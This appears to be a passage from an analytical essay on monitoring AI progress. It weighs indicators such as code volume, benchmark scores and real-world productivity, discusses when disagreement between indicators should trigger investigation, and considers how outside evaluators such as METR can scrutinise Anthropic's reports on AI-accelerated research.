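If code rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with infinite code, it would rise by only 26%. Code beyond that 180% increase therefore adds almost nothing until people spend less effort on each release or AI takes over more of the later steps.

Anthropic has reported the same pattern in its own work. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that even with such bottlenecks, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Lines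 of code on GitHub have grown much more than commits, which gives some reason to doubt that the new code is as concise.

Code volume is therefore also a partly broken indicator. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. People may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Those tasks produce commits but perhaps very little of value.

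A lag is harder to rule out. Demirer and colleagues checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or users need more time to find the good ones, and the data can't yet show which. Tracking the apps launched in late 2025 for another year would help, because if discovery is slow, some of them should eventually find an audience.

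The gap between code and releases is most useful to a monitor as a number to track. If AI starts doing the reviewing and decision-making, releases should begin to catch up with commits, which would be a clearer sign of automation than any further rise in code.

### Test results and real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for a similar mismatch. Performance on pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

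The best-known measurement comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower, while the same kind of AI was doing very well on coding benchmarks. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, wrote in its summary of a talk on these studies by METR's Joel Becker that the two kinds of measurement "can give surprisingly different answers".

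METR then tested one explanation by giving an AI agent 18 real tasks and scoring its code both with automatic tests and on whether it was ready to use. The code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. The model and the tasks were the same, so the difference came from the scoring rule alone. The automatic tests were therefore a poor indicator for an observer interested in useful software.

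Uneven progress probably explains some of the rest, because benchmarks mostly contain well-defined tasks and the developers worked on large projects they knew well. A lag may also contribute. Demirer and colleagues cite other studies of coding agents that found gains of 35% to 40%, which could mean the tools have improved or people have learned to use them. The studies differed in participants and methods, so we can't tell which.

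The evaluation gap between test scores and real use has persisted for years and has several causes, so an alarm that went off whenever the two differed would never stop. A change in the gap would be informative. If measured gains in real work suddenly matched test scores, one of the obstacles that had kept AI's effects small would have disappeared.

### When disagreement is a good alarm

The main argument for watching disagreement is that it reveals changes that averages hide. A jump in one dangerous skill barely moves a composite index, but it can open a wide gap between that skill and others that usually rise with it. Disagreement also exposes faulty indicators, which are hidden in an average and may be outvoted. It can appear early, too. Claude's share of research jumped months before Anthropic's published estimates of its pace reached two, so anyone who had investigated the jump would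 have had early warning.

One argument against watching for disagreement is that it produces many false alarms, and people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. Ten indicators make 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of looking strange in an ordinary month, the observer should expect about five false alarms a year. The real number would be higher, because AI progress is uneven and developers change how they train their models, so the usual relations between indicators keep shifting.

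The more serious objection is that watching for disagreement misses a fault that every indicator shares, the case that the beta-factor model describes. If leaked questions raise two benchmarks by 2 standard deviations, the disagreement part of the distance is zero, just as it is after a real and broad advance. At Perpignan the third sensor disagreed only because the ice that blocked the other two had not affected it. Disagreement can therefore reveal a shared fault only if at least one indicator in the portfolio is immune to it.

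These objections are a strong case against taking costly action in response to disagreement, but a much weaker case against investigating further if that takes little time or money.

### Combining the rules

The rules fit different parts of a portfolio. Where several indicators measure the same capability, a two-of-three vote copes with one bad reading. Where indicators cover different routes to the event, a majority makes no sense, because the event may come by only one route, and a single alarm should be enough to start an investigation. An average is useful for the broad trend. Disagreement tells an observer where to look, and combining it with the average distinguishes four situations:

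| Average | Disagreement | What it may mean | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | Usual | Nothing new, or a shared fault that hides a change | Keep to the schedule, and test occasionally for shared faults |
| On trend | Unusual | A jump in one capability, a broken indicator or a lag | Investigate before relying on the average |
| Above trend | Usual | A broad advance, or a shared fault that raises scores | Check with an indicator the fault can't affect, and start to prepare |
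| Above trend | Unusual | An advance that is strongest in some areas | Prepare for those areas first, and investigate the rest |

The following example shows when investigating a split is worth the cost. It uses three independent standard indicators, a prior of 10% and a preparation cost of 1, as in the earlier budget example. Under the combined rule, the observer prepares if all three indicators fire, does nothing if none do, and investigates at a cost of 0.1 if they split. The investigation recognises 90% of real events and wrongly confirms an event in 10% of cases where there is none. The table gives the expected cost of each rule, so lower is better.

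| Rule | Harm of 8 | Harm of 20 | Harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare if one of three fires | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Prepare if two of three fire | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prepare only if all three fire | 0.44 | 1.03 | 2.49 |
| Investigate when they split | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Investigating helps most in the middle column. When the harm is small, a simple majority vote does almost as well. When the harm is very large, preparing at the first alarm is better than risking an investigation that wrongly finds nothing. The table is also based on the assumptions that an investigation takes no time and uses evidence separate from the three indicators, both of which favor investigating.

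### Who investigates

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic's pace used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. If capabilities double every four months, they grow by about half in eleven weeks. An investigation that has to negotiate access after a disagreement appears could easily take twice as long, so access agreements have to be in place beforehand.

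Outsiders can't do this work with public data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies. Toner and colleagues find that such evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, which they describe as patchy. Yet a company that supplies the disputed figures is badly placed to be their only judge. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. The later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had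 already crossed the early warning threshold. Both reviews found a problem in Anthropic's account that readers of the public version would have struggled to find.

METR's independence has limits too. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they do give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's redactions are a further limit. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That risk is real, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a second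 evaluator or a regulator who is bound to secrecy, and one of them should be able to repeat the analysis.

Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If two teams interpreted the same records differently, their disagreement would show how much the conclusion depends on judgement. All the teams would still rely on the company's records, so somebody should also follow indicators that the company doesn't produce.

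The observer also has to decide in advance what happens during the investigation. A reactor channel that loses power generally counts as a vote for shutdown, because an unnecessary shutdown is much safer than a missed one. On the 737 MAX, inaction was the safer choice, so the redesigned software does nothing when its sensors disagree. For AI, a sensible rule would be to act on the more worrying reading when a precaution is easy to reverse, such as monitoring agents more closely or delaying wider access for them, and to wait for the investigators before taking steps that are harder to reverse. A missing reading should count as a vote to investigate, whether an evaluator skipped a model or a developer withheld the result.
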